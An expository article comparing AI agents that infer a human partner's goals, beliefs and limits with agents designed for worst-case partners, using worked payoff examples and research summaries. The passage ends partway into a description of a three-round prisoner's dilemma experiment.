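# Working with imperfect people: AI agents that infer a partner's mind and AI agents that prepare for the worst

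## The choice between inferring a partner's mind and preparing for the worst

An AI agent that works with people has to allow for their mistakes. It can watch the person, estimate what that person wants, believes and can do, and adapt. Or it can follow a strategy that its designers picked because it does tolerably well with any partner the agent might meet. Which approach works better depends partly on how often the agent and the person will work together.

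*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) introduces its cooking robot with a scene in which it is making a salad with a person. The person goes to the cupboard and comes back with chocolate. They may have picked up the wrong packet, in which case the robot should put the chocolate back and pass the olives. Or they may think the packet holds croutons. If the robot then swapped it without telling them, they would still hold the false belief and reach for the same packet next time. The chocolate may also be for a later dessert, in which case the robot should leave it on the counter and keep chopping. Or the person may have given up on the salad, and any more lettuce the robot chops will be wasted.

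The robot built by Ghose and colleagues checks whether a person has switched dishes. It stores ways to cook up to 30 recipes and tracks possible sequences of the person's past actions. When none of these sequences fits any recipe, it infers that the person has switched. This rule can lead the robot to treat a slip as a change of mind. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) list distinguishing mistakes from intentional deviations as a problem that is still unsolved. They note that language models do well on many tests of reasoning about other minds, but that the results change with the wording of the task and do not establish that the skill holds up over a long collaboration.

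### Basic terms

A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and it may depend on what has happened so far. The *payoff* is a numerical score for how well the task went. The *best response* to a partner is the policy that gives the highest payoff with that partner, or the highest average payoff if there is a group of partners. *Regret* is how far an agent's payoff falls below that of the best response to the partner it actually met. An *interaction* is one round, task or session with the same partner. Researchers use different units, which may be one question in a guessing game or one whole recipe, so a count of interactions means little unless the unit is known.

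Some invented payoffs for the chocolate case show how the terms fit together. Suppose the person has either slipped or switched to a dessert.

| What the robot does | Payoff if the person slipped | Payoff if the person switched |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the chocolate back and goes on with the salad | 10 | 0 |
| Starts on the dessert | 0 | 8 |
| Asks before doing either | 6 | 6 |

If the person slipped, the best response is to put the chocolate back, and asking has a regret of 4. If the person switched, the best response is to start on the dessert. Asking has a regret of 2 in that case, and putting the chocolate back has a regret of 8.

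### How people fall short of their own goals

A *suboptimal partner* is a person whose actions do not best serve their own goals. The simplest cause is a random slip, in which the person plans well but does something else by accident. Researchers usually model this as *noisily rational choice*, which assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely. A parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action, from random choice at β = 0 to nearly perfect choice when β is large.

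People plan a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. This is usually sensible, but it occasionally leads to mistakes, such as getting locked out without their keys. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how an observer might distinguish such planning failures from slips in carrying out a plan. Someone who takes one step out of the door and turns back for the keys has probably slipped, while someone who gets as far as the bus stop before turning back probably failed to plan.

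Their experiments show that a model that allows only for slips can misread a person's goal. People watched a character in a maze try to reach a red gem behind two doors. The character used up a key on the first door without collecting the other keys, and got stuck at the second. The 18 observers in the analysis recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they knew the character could no longer reach the gem. The noisily rational model instead assigned more probability to a yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. An assistant built on that model would have tended to help fetch the wrong gem.

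A person can also plan well from a false belief. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pedestrian who walks fast while looking at a phone and may not know that a car is coming. An agent that recognises a false belief still has to decide what to do about it. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated homes, in which a resident named David is wrong about where the apple is. The robot should keep quiet while the mistake does no harm, and bring the apple from the refrigerator once David's search has failed. Current systems do this poorly. The paper's own system reached a precise-intervention rate of 36.63% and a task accuracy of 14.36%, while vision-language models without its added machinery stayed below 12.05% and 3.80%.

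A systematic bias pushes a person's choices the same way every time, so more observation doesn't average it out as it does random slips. For example, people overrate their control over chance events, weigh losses more heavily than gains, or discount the near future too steeply. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a robot that treated a biased person as merely noisy could end up with a worse estimate of the person's goals than if it had never watched them. When the robot had the right model of the bias, watching improved its estimate, and for most kinds of bias it learned more from a person with some degree of the bias than from a perfectly rational one. In one example, a short-sighted driver swings out to pass only if they care about speed, while a far-sighted driver merges the same way whatever their preference, so the robot learns nothing from watching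 the far-sighted driver.

Lack of skill is easy to confuse with preference. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) observe in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* that a person who always leaves the bulky objects to a household robot may be dividing the labour deliberately or may be unable to lift them. The robot needs to know which is true to decide which jobs it can hand over next time.

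An unfamiliar convention is an unusual case because both partners may be acting competently. A convention is a shared way of coordinating, such as driving on the right. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) compares it to a common language, since two competent speakers of different languages will still fail together. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) separates conventions from the rules of a task. Someone who plays basketball with a new friend has to learn the friend's habits but can still use everything they know about the game. The poor result comes from the mismatch between the partners, and the agent may be the one that should change.

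### The two designs

*Theory-of-mind inference* estimates a person's goals, beliefs and limits from their behaviour, assuming that these produce it. (Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others "theory of mind".) The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the person, such as "wants a salad and often makes mistakes" and "wants a dessert and rarely makes mistakes", and an assumption about how each such person would act. After each action the person takes, the agent gives more weight to the hypotheses that made the action likely and less to the rest, usually by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the best action given its current estimate.

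Inferring a partner's mind depends on an assumed model of how people act. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, state that real people will not behave as such a model predicts under any setting of its parameters. A model with this fault is called *misspecified*, and the practical question is how much harm the misfit does.

To find a *worst-case-robust strategy*, designers specify a set of possible partners, find each candidate policy's worst result with any of them, and choose the policy whose worst result is best. They can use *maximin utility*, choosing the policy with the highest minimum payoff, or *minimax regret*, choosing the one with the smallest maximum regret. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) recommends maximin utility where the result must never fall below some floor, as with casualties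 in surgery. Minimax regret suits cases where the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible. Of the three policies in the table, asking is best by both criteria, with a minimum payoff of 6 and a maximum regret of 4.

The guarantee covers only the partners in the stated set. A robust agent can still adapt to its partner, because its policy may depend on the past. For example, a worst-case-robust robot can ask about the chocolate once and remember the answer. The two designs therefore differ in whether the agent relies on an estimate of this particular person or on a guarantee across a set of possible people, and an agent can use some of each.

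### Two methods that resemble them

A *black-box model* also predicts what a person will do, but learns this from data without assuming anything about goals or beliefs. After enough evenings in the same kitchen, it might correctly predict chocolate on Fridays without representing the reason. An agent can plan well with such predictions until the situation changes. Swamy and colleagues gave both kinds of model recordings of a simulated driver near a car that held a constant speed, then had a robot car try to merge in front of that driver. The black-box model did not predict that the driver would make room, but the theory-of-mind model did because its designers had built in the assumption that drivers avoid collisions. The study compares inference with black-box prediction and with learning by trial and error, but does not include a worst-case-robust strategy.

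The other source of confusion is the word "robust", which researchers often use for a single policy that does well on average over many partners. A well-known example is Fictitious Co-Play, from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021). This method first trains agents on a task by having them play with copies of themselves, and saves both the finished agents and earlier versions. It then trains one new agent as the best response to the whole collection. In the study, that agent scored higher with unfamiliar human partners than agents from three other training methods, none of which was designed for the worst case.

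The payoff table shows that the action with the best average payoff can differ from the one with the best worst case. If nine people in ten have slipped, putting the chocolate back has an average payoff of 9 and asking has 6. Training on that population therefore favours putting it back, which leaves the tenth person with nothing. An agent that prepares for the worst asks, whatever the proportions. Villin and colleagues make the general point that training on a fixed mix of partners secures the best result only for that mix.

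An average-trained policy can still adapt to its partner. Sriraman and colleagues give theirs a memory so that it can learn a partner's strategy from the history of play, though it may earn less reward with any one partner than a policy made for that partner. Tisnikar and colleagues argue that average-trained policies usually lack an explicit model of the person that the agent could carry over to a different task.

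### Why the number of interactions matters

At a first meeting, an inferring agent has little except its initial assumptions, but it gathers data as it works with its partner. In simulated household tasks, the method of Tisnikar and colleagues recovered a partner's hidden abilities after only a few tasks and reused the estimate in new ones. More data help less when the agent's model is misspecified, because the agent may only become more confident in a wrong answer.

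Early errors also have less effect on the average payoff when there are more rounds, and the choice of measure can determine which approach looks better. Suppose a robot that always asks earns 6 in every round. A robot that relies on inference misjudges its partner at first, earning 2 in each of the first three rounds and 10 in every round after that. In round five, the inferring robot earns more, 10 to 6, but its cumulative payoff is still lower, 26 to 30. The totals are equal at 36 after round six. An experiment that stopped after five rounds could favor either robot, depending on which figure the researchers reported. Over 100 rounds, the early errors lower the inferring robot's average payoff by about a quarter of a point per round.

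Theorists often score an agent by its average payoff over infinitely many rounds, as Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) do in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. A finite run of early losses doesn't lower this average unless it also affects later payoffs. This makes proofs easier, but the average is a poor guide for someone who will switch the robot off after a bad week.

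The person also changes during the interaction. In *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019), ten participants played a version of Twenty Questions with two AI players, over 20 target words. One player treated the yes-or-no answers as fixed facts about the word. The other assumed that the person had an idea of how the AI chose its questions and was answering to steer it. Participants earned more cumulative reward with the second player, and the difference became statistically significant after 12 questions. Both players inferred something about the person, so the study does not test worst-case design.

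When a partner adapts to the agent, an early error can also become permanent. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest that a partner might retreat to a safe but mediocre strategy if the agent at first fails to behave as expected. If the robot keeps putting the chocolate back, for example, the person may stop fetching anything. A common way of computing regret leaves out this loss, because it holds the partner's actions fixed and considers only what the agent could have received against them. Loftin and Oliehoek instead compare the agent's payoff with what it would have received if it had followed another strategy from the start and the partner had reacted to that.

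### Wrong goals and excessive caution

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, which an assistant can rarely observe directly. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that the assistant cannot observe and has to infer from the person's actions. The paper presents an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. In a study with people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed.

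An assistant that assumes every action reflects what the person wants will learn the person's mistakes as if they were preferences. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a user who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee by steering it with a joystick, but lacks the skill to keep the cup level. If the robot assumes that the user could have shown it any motion, it concludes that the user prefers to spill coffee. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes the general point that inferring what people want from what they do requires some knowledge of how they plan.

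Too much caution can also keep a robot from learning or moving. Jonnavittula and Losey prove, for an idealised user who always makes the best choice available, that a robot which overestimates the user's abilities can become certain of the wrong goal, while one which underestimates them can, at worst, learn nothing from any number of demonstrations. In the freezing robot problem, a robot in a crowd judges every path forward unsafe and stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) applies the same explanation to milder cases, such as an autonomous car that creeps across an intersection, and cites a threefold loss of performance in crowds not dense enough to stop a robot altogether.

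## How an agent infers a person's goals, beliefs and limits

In theory-of-mind inference, an agent uses a model of how people act to work backward from what a person did to the goals and limits that would explain it.

### One update, step by step

In the example of the person who comes back from the cupboard with chocolate, the agent starts with only two hypotheses, that the person wants a salad or that they want a dessert. It gives each a probability of 0.5.

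The agent then works out how likely each hypothesis makes the action. This requires an assumption about how people choose, which is usually noisily rational choice. A person with goal θ in state s takes action a with probability

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a, θ)) / Σ<sub>b</sub> exp(β · Q(s, b, θ))

Here Q(s, a, θ) is the total payoff the person can expect under goal θ if they take action a and then act as well as they can. The sum covers every available action b, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose fetching the right packet is worth 1 to the person and fetching the wrong one is worth 0. If β = 1, someone who wants a dessert takes the chocolate with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, while someone who wants a salad takes the chocolate by mistake with probability 0.27.

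Using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the action under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The two goals started out equally likely, so the probability that the person wants the dessert is now 0.73. If the agent had assumed β = 5, this probability would be 0.99, because the agent would expect a person who wants a salad to make this mistake less than once in a hundred trips.

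The last step is to plan, which means choosing the action with the highest average payoff, based on the earlier table. At a 0.73 chance of a dessert, starting on the dessert averages 5.8, putting the chocolate back averages 2.7 and asking averages 6, so the robot that assumed β = 1 asks. At 0.99, starting on the dessert averages 7.9, so the robot that assumed β = 5 goes ahead. If the person had slipped, the robot that asked earns 6 and the robot that went ahead earns nothing.

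More observations help correct the mistake. Each choice that points to one goal multiplies the odds of that goal by e<sup>β</sup>, so one correct choice cancels one slip, whatever the value of β. The agent's overconfidence lasts longer. Suppose the person's true β is 1 and the agent assumes 5. After one choice, the agent is 99% sure of the goal it thinks most likely but is right only 73% of the time. After three choices, it is at least 99% sure and is right 82% of the time.

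### How reliable to assume the person is

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that this asymmetry holds for noisily rational choice in general. As the assumed β rises, the agent concentrates its belief on fewer goals. If the person has made a mistake, the probability of their action under the true goal falls exponentially with β, but if they never make mistakes, the true goal remains among the best explanations at any β. The paper therefore advises designers who cannot measure β to guess low.

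They also describe measuring it by giving the person a goal that the agent already knows and seeing how well they pursue that goal. In their simulated grid worlds, the agent estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback, then inferred an unknown goal from five more. When the simulated people were very error-prone, this worked much better than assuming β = 1 and about as well as knowing the true value.

A low guess for β makes the agent slower to act. In the chocolate example, the robot starts on the dessert only if its probability is above 0.75. If the robot assumes β = 1, the choices that point to a dessert must outnumber those that point to a salad by two. If it assumes β = 0.1, they must outnumber them by 11, and a robot that meets the person for only one evening may never stop asking. The regret figures in Ghosal and colleagues don't include this delay, because they score the plan that is best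 for the agent's average estimate of the goal, and that plan can be right while the agent is still very unsure.

### A game in which only the person knows the goal

So far the person has acted as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes what later writers usually call an assistance game, in which the person and the robot share a goal that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and sees everything the person does.

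The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips. A robot that took this choice at face value would conclude that the human clearly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, they give up 0.04 on their own items, which an observer who considered only the first step would count as a small mistake. But the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

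Games in which each player has private information are generally very hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. Here the goal is the only private information, which lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a planning problem for a single agent. This agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see but does not know the goal. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible goal. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard type of planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden. With 100 states of the world and 10 goals, the POMDP has 1,000 hidden states.

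The robot can therefore play optimally without the full history, using only the current state and its current probabilities for the goals. The problem is still hard, since with 10 goals and five actions the coordinator has almost ten million rules to choose from at every step. The solution also assumes that the human and the robot have agreed on their policies in advance.

A robot may miss what a person is trying to tell it if it assumes the person acts as if alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second can take it at the side or on top. The person wants the first shape and puts the block at the side. A robot that assumes the person builds as if alone gives this move a probability of 1 under the first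 shape and ½ under the second, even if it thinks the person never makes a mistake. If its starting probability for the first shape is b, its updated probability is 2b/(1 + b). Starting from 0.25, it reaches only 0.4 and completes the wrong shape. Whenever b is below one third, no move the person makes at that point can prevent this.

A robot can do better if it expects the person to consider how it will interpret the move. It reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for optimal play in games where the players can match each goal to its own action. They tested the method only in their block-building simulation.

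Guarantees also exist for pairs who have to work out their signals as they go. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives both players learning algorithms for T rounds in which the goal may change every time, as long as the changes do not depend on earlier play. It compares their total payoff with about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall from that benchmark grows roughly as T<sup>3/4</sup>, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players share a code from the start. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. However, the guarantees require the person to follow a prescribed algorithm too, which a suboptimal partner is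 unlikely to do.

### Planning with a very large number of goals

*AssistanceZero* simplifies the problem by first fixing a model of the person. The assistant then only has to find the best response to that model, and finding it is also a POMDP. Earlier work on such games had used fewer than 20 goals, far fewer than the Minecraft house-building task has. In that task, the person sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant doesn't. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

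A standard trial-and-error learning method failed at this task. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. A simulated builder needed 203 actions with this assistant and 200 alone. The paper's method separates prediction from planning. A neural network uses the history to predict the person's next action and which type of block belongs in each place. A search procedure then uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before the assistant acts. With this assistant, the same simulated builder needed 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house.

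The choice of human model also mattered. The researchers trained assistants with eight models. Two of these assumed that people act to maximise their payoff, one of them in a way close to noisily rational choice. These two models completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%, and they produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined planning towards a goal with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. The successful design therefore mixes theory-of-mind inference with black-box prediction.

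In the human study, each of 16 participants built the same house five times. After a practice session, they built it alone and with three different helpers, in varying order. Participants rated the helpers from 1 to 5:

| Helper | Average helpfulness rating |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper | 1.7 |
| *AssistanceZero* assistant | 3.1 |
| Expert human helper | 4.0 |

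Participants needed fewer actions with the *AssistanceZero* assistant, and they were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, it went on to break others. Each person built only one house with each helper, so the study shows that inference can help within a single task, but not whether the assistant would improve over several houses with the same person. The study also did not include an assistant designed to be robust to the worst case.

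### Forgetting and false beliefs

A single β represents every mistake as a random slip. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) instead models people who forget. In a T-shaped maze, a simulated person sees an object in a room at the bottom and has to remember it to find the matching object at one end of the top corridor. At every step, each memory of the object may disappear, with a probability that differs from person to person. The person then does whatever is best given what they still remember.

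Different forgetting rates produce recognisably different behaviour. A person with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the right end. At a rate of 0.4 they look several times before they leave, and at 0.7 they turn back to check. At a rate of 1 they pick an end at random without looking. An agent that allowed only for slips would attribute the turning back to chance.

The agent has to estimate the person's forgetting rate, which is fixed, and what the person remembers, which keeps changing. It uses nested particle filtering, which keeps a set of possible rates and, for each rate, a set of simulated memories. Each time the person moves, the agent updates the simulated memories, works out what someone with each memory would probably have done, and gives more weight to the rates and memories that fit the actual move. Averaged over many simulated people, the error in the estimated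 rate fell by 90% within 45 steps, and most of the improvement came in the first two or three trips through the maze. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6 before it settled, because the two rates produce similar behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues then built an assistant that could do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen, or tell them where to go. Reminders carried a small penalty and directions a larger one. The assistant learned to leave people alone if their forgetting rate was 0.3 or less. It gave reminders and directions to people with moderate rates, and relied more on directions at rates of 0.9 and above, where people would forget a reminder immediately.

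These results come from simulated people who forget exactly as the agent assumes, in a maze whose rules the agent knows. They show that the agent can recover a memory limit when its model is right. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, using a wrong model mattered much more than which bias the person had.

### What the person thinks the AI is doing

People also form beliefs about the agent. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, give the example of a person and an AI agent who need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. The hydrant is closer to the person. If the agent assumes that the person will go for the nearest tool, it has to make the long trip to the extinguisher. If the person is watching the agent, it can instead head for the hydrant, and the person will see this and fetch the extinguisher.

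To model the person, the researchers trained a neural network on recorded games to predict how people move towards a given goal if they ignore their partner. They then assumed that people expect the agent to move in the same way, and that people use Bayes' rule to guess the agent's goal from its moves. They trained the agent in simulation to work with partners who reason like this.

The researchers tested each part with people recruited online, who played on an 8-by-8 grid. The person and the agent could each go to either of two goals, a star or a triangle, and scored only if both ended up at the same one. They could see each other but not communicate.

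In the first experiment, 190 people played 30 games each. The network predicted 79% of the moves of people it had not seen, compared with 45% for a model that assumed people always took the shortest path. In the second, 300 people watched recordings of an AI policy's moves and guessed its goal. They were right only 55–60% of the time when the policy just pursued its goal, and did much better when the researchers had used the belief model to train it to make its goal obvious.

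In the main experiment, each of 400 people played 30 games with one of five agents. These included an agent that took account of people's beliefs, one that modelled only their behaviour, and two trained to do well on average over many partners, one of them by Fictitious Co-Play. The agent that took account of beliefs scored significantly higher than all the others. In one layout, this agent moved upwards at the start to show that it was going for the star, and 10 of 12 people followed. An agent trained only with copies of itself moved downwards, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the same shape as it did.

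The belief-based agent's advantage depends on whether people try to interpret its moves. In simulations with partners who did, it scored 0.77, and the agent that modelled only behaviour scored 0.66. With partners who didn't, the belief-based agent scored 0.58, below the behaviour-only agent's 0.63 and no better than the two average-trained agents. The human results suggest people did interpret the moves in this game. Yu and colleagues learned their model from earlier players and assumed it would not change, so the experiment supports giving an agent a model of people's beliefs but doesn't test whether it helps to keep updating that model for one person over 30 games. None of the five agents was worst-case-robust.

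### Why good advice can leave someone worse off

An assistant that can only make suggestions also needs to know whether the person will follow a suggestion and what the person will do otherwise. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows why with a task that has at most two steps. Going left at the start ends the task with a payoff of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right gives a payoff of 1 and left gives -1, so the best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user goes left at the start. If they reached the second choice, they would pick at random, for an average payoff of 0.

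Suppose the assistant always suggests going right. The user accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise follows their own habits.

- With probability 1 − α, they reject the first suggestion, go left and get 0.5.
- With probability α, they go right and face the second choice. They accept the next suggestion with probability α and get 1, or else pick at random and get 0 on average. The second choice is therefore worth α to them.

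The average payoff is (1 − α)/2 + α<sup>2</sup>, which is higher than 0.5 only if α is above one half. A user who accepts 80% of suggestions averages 0.74, while one who accepts 25% averages 0.44, which is less than with no help. The advice leads the second user away from a safe outcome and into a situation they can handle only if they keep following it. The assistant should suggest that this user go left, even though that is not the best plan for the task.

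Dieckow and Murena prove that an assistant which knows the user's acceptance probability and fallback habits, and plans with them, never leaves the user worse off than they would be without help. Their assistant starts without this knowledge and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability and the habits, allowing for the chance that a user who does what it suggested would have done so anyway. In a simulated navigation task with users who accepted at most 30% of suggestions, it did much better than an assistant that always suggested the best plan, and about as well as one that knew the users' acceptance probability and habits from the start. Performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept, which resembles the danger of setting β too high.

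The two-step task also shows why learning about a user can lower the assistant's reward. If the assistant suggests going left at the start, the user goes left whether or not they are listening, so the assistant learns nothing about α. To learn about α, it has to suggest going right. On average, this policy loses at most 0.06 per round, which happens when α is 0.25. If α turns out to be 0.9, the same policy gains 0.36 per round. The test is more valuable when more rounds remain.

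The same problem arises when an assistant proposes changes to a document or a program. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, assume that large changes are harder to check, so people accept them only if the benefit is also large. A rejection may then mean that the proposal was bad or that it was too much work to evaluate. They prove that a reply reveals the most about a person's tolerance for large changes when the proposal is big enough that the person will probably reject it. Smaller and larger proposals reveal less, because people accept or reject small changes for other reasons and nearly everyone rejects enormous ones.

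They tested this with simulated users, whom the assistant had to guide to one of four goals in at most five proposals. When checking was hard, an assistant that planned two proposals ahead and considered what it would learn from each reply succeeded 51.5% of the time. An assistant that made the same inferences but planned only one proposal ahead succeeded 21.5% of the time. When checking was easier, planning two proposals ahead gave no advantage.

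An agent can quickly form useful estimates of a person's preferences. In a day-trip planning task in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the agent's estimates became more accurate over the first five rounds of advice, and the simulated user accepted many more suggestions. After ten rounds the acceptance rate declined, probably because fewer acceptable suggestions were left.

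## How an agent prepares for the worst partner

Designers who prepare an agent for the worst choose its policy before it meets anyone, using a list of possible partners.

### Lowest payoff and largest regret

Let U(π, σ) be the average payoff of policy π with partner σ, and B(σ) the payoff of the best response to that partner. The regret of the policy is then R(π, σ) = B(σ) − U(π, σ). The two criteria are:

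- maximin utility, which selects the policy with the highest min<sub>σ</sub> U(π, σ)
- minimax regret, which selects the policy with the lowest max<sub>σ</sub> R(π, σ)

In the chocolate example, both criteria favoured asking. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that the two criteria agree only in special cases, although people sometimes confuse them. They disagree in this invented example, in which a robot is about to make dinner with a partner who is either a practised cook or a beginner.

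| What the robot does | Payoff with a practised cook | Payoff with a beginner | Lowest payoff | Largest regret | Average if 7 in 10 are practised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks alone | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.7 |
| Gives the person easy jobs | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Splits the work equally | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.0 |

A maximin robot cooks alone because that guarantees a score of at least 3. A minimax-regret robot hands out easy jobs, which keeps its score within 2 points of the best possible. A robot trained for the average splits the work, which fails completely with a beginner.

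According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the statistician Abraham Wald studied worst-case criteria in 1950 because he was concerned about how to specify the probabilities needed to calculate an average. A year later, Leonard Savage called one such criterion, maximin, "ultrapessimistic". The paper adds that when someone uses maximin to choose a medical treatment, the results of a trial don't affect the choice.

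Similarly, suppose the kitchen robot could start cooking alone, watch the person, and split the work if they turned out to be practised. Compared with always cooking alone, this would give a higher payoff with a practised cook and the same payoff with a beginner. The lowest payoff would still be 3, so a designer who uses only maximin has no reason to prefer the robot that learns.

Minimax regret has a different weakness, which Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954: adding an option can change the agent's choice even if the agent doesn't take the new option. Suppose the robot can also teach, which earns 0 with a practised cook and 9 with a beginner. The best possible payoff with a beginner is now 9, which raises the largest regret for easy jobs to 7. The largest regret for cooking alone stays at 6, so the robot switches to cooking alone. *Econometrics For Decision Making* argues that this is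 no reason to reject the criterion. When minimax regret selects a single action, no other action does at least as well in every case and better in some.

### An adversary who picks the mix of partners

Villin and colleagues treat the choice of a policy as a game in which a learner picks the policy and an imaginary adversary picks how often each partner turns up. In the maximin version, the learner tries to raise the average payoff and the adversary tries to lower it. In the regret version, the adversary tries to raise the average regret. The partners also include a copy of the agent, since two identical robots may have to work together.

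If the adversary knew the learner's policy, it could send the worst partner every time. But in the game neither side sees the other's choice, so the learner might not be able to secure as much as it could if it knew the adversary's mix of partners. If it can, the game has a value. Villin and colleagues prove that their game has one, using a result from *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023), which studied unknown environments.

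The proof first replaces any policy that acts at random with a lottery over policies that don't. If the lottery gives policy d a probability φ(d), and the adversary sends partner σ with probability β(σ), the average payoff is

Σ<sub>d</sub> Σ<sub>σ</sub> φ(d) β(σ) U(d, σ)

The expected payoff is linear in the learner's probabilities when the adversary's are fixed, and vice versa. The minimax theorem guarantees that every such game has a value, as long as both players choose from finite lists. The same argument works for regret.

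In the dinner example, the value of the regret game is 1.5. If half of the partners are beginners, giving the partner easy jobs and splitting the work equally both have an average regret of 1.5, and cooking alone has 3, so the learner cannot get below 1.5 against this mix. It can also hold its average regret to 1.5 with either partner by giving easy jobs three-quarters of the time and splitting the work equally the rest of the time.

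Villin and colleagues stress that a best response to the worst mix is not enough. For example, always splitting the work is a best response to the half-and-half mix, but it has a regret of 3 with a beginner. The learner needs a policy that also performs well when the mix changes.

### How the training works

The training method is called gradient descent-ascent. It improves the policy and worsens the mix in small alternating steps:

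1. Start with a random policy and give every partner the same probability.
2. Estimate the policy's payoff with each partner, and its regret if that is the criterion.
3. Raise the probability of partners with whom the policy has a low payoff or a high regret.
4. Change the policy slightly so that it earns more on the current mix.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then return the policy and mix from a randomly chosen round.

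Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that this procedure converges for a simple class of policies. The proof covers only a single learner, so when the agent is partnered with a copy of itself, Villin and colleagues use an older version of its policy for the copy. In their cooking experiments, the adversary also chose a partner at random 5% of the time, which kept the estimates for all partners up to date.

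### Partners who are not on the list

A real partner will rarely match anyone on the list exactly. Villin and colleagues measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences in their action probabilities in the situation where they differ most. If every real partner is within a distance ε of someone on the list, and the task has T steps with rewards of at most r per step, the guaranteed lowest payoff falls by less than εT<sup>2</sup>r/2 and the largest regret rises by less than εT<sup>2</sup>r.

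The possible loss grows with the square of the task's length because a small difference in behaviour changes the reward at each step and can also lead the pair into a different situation, which affects all the remaining steps. Doubling the task's length quadruples the possible loss but only doubles the maximum reward. For any fixed ε, the guarantee therefore becomes worthless once the task is long enough.

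This is a problem for long collaborations. Designers get a very loose guarantee if they treat a hundred evenings in the kitchen as one task. They can keep the tighter guarantee by treating each evening as a separate task, but then the robot starts every evening with no memory of the person.

The bound can be useless even for short tasks. In the three-round game that Villin and colleagues used as a test, the largest reward was 5 and ε was 0.5, so the formula allows a loss of up to 11.25, while the guaranteed payoff on the training list was only 3. The theorem therefore does not explain the good results in that test.

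Training with more varied partners helps in practice. In *PopGen* (2026), larger training populations were more diverse and led to higher rewards with the worst unseen partner. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play received zero reward with their worst partners.

### Three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Villin and colleagues had their agents play three rounds with the same partner, and the agents could respond to earlier rounds.

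The training list had nine simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one acted at random, and the others reacted to the agent's moves in various ways. The researchers then tested the agents with 512 random variations on these programs. A variation's probability of cooperating could differ from the original program's by up to 25 percentage points. The scores are totals over the three rounds.

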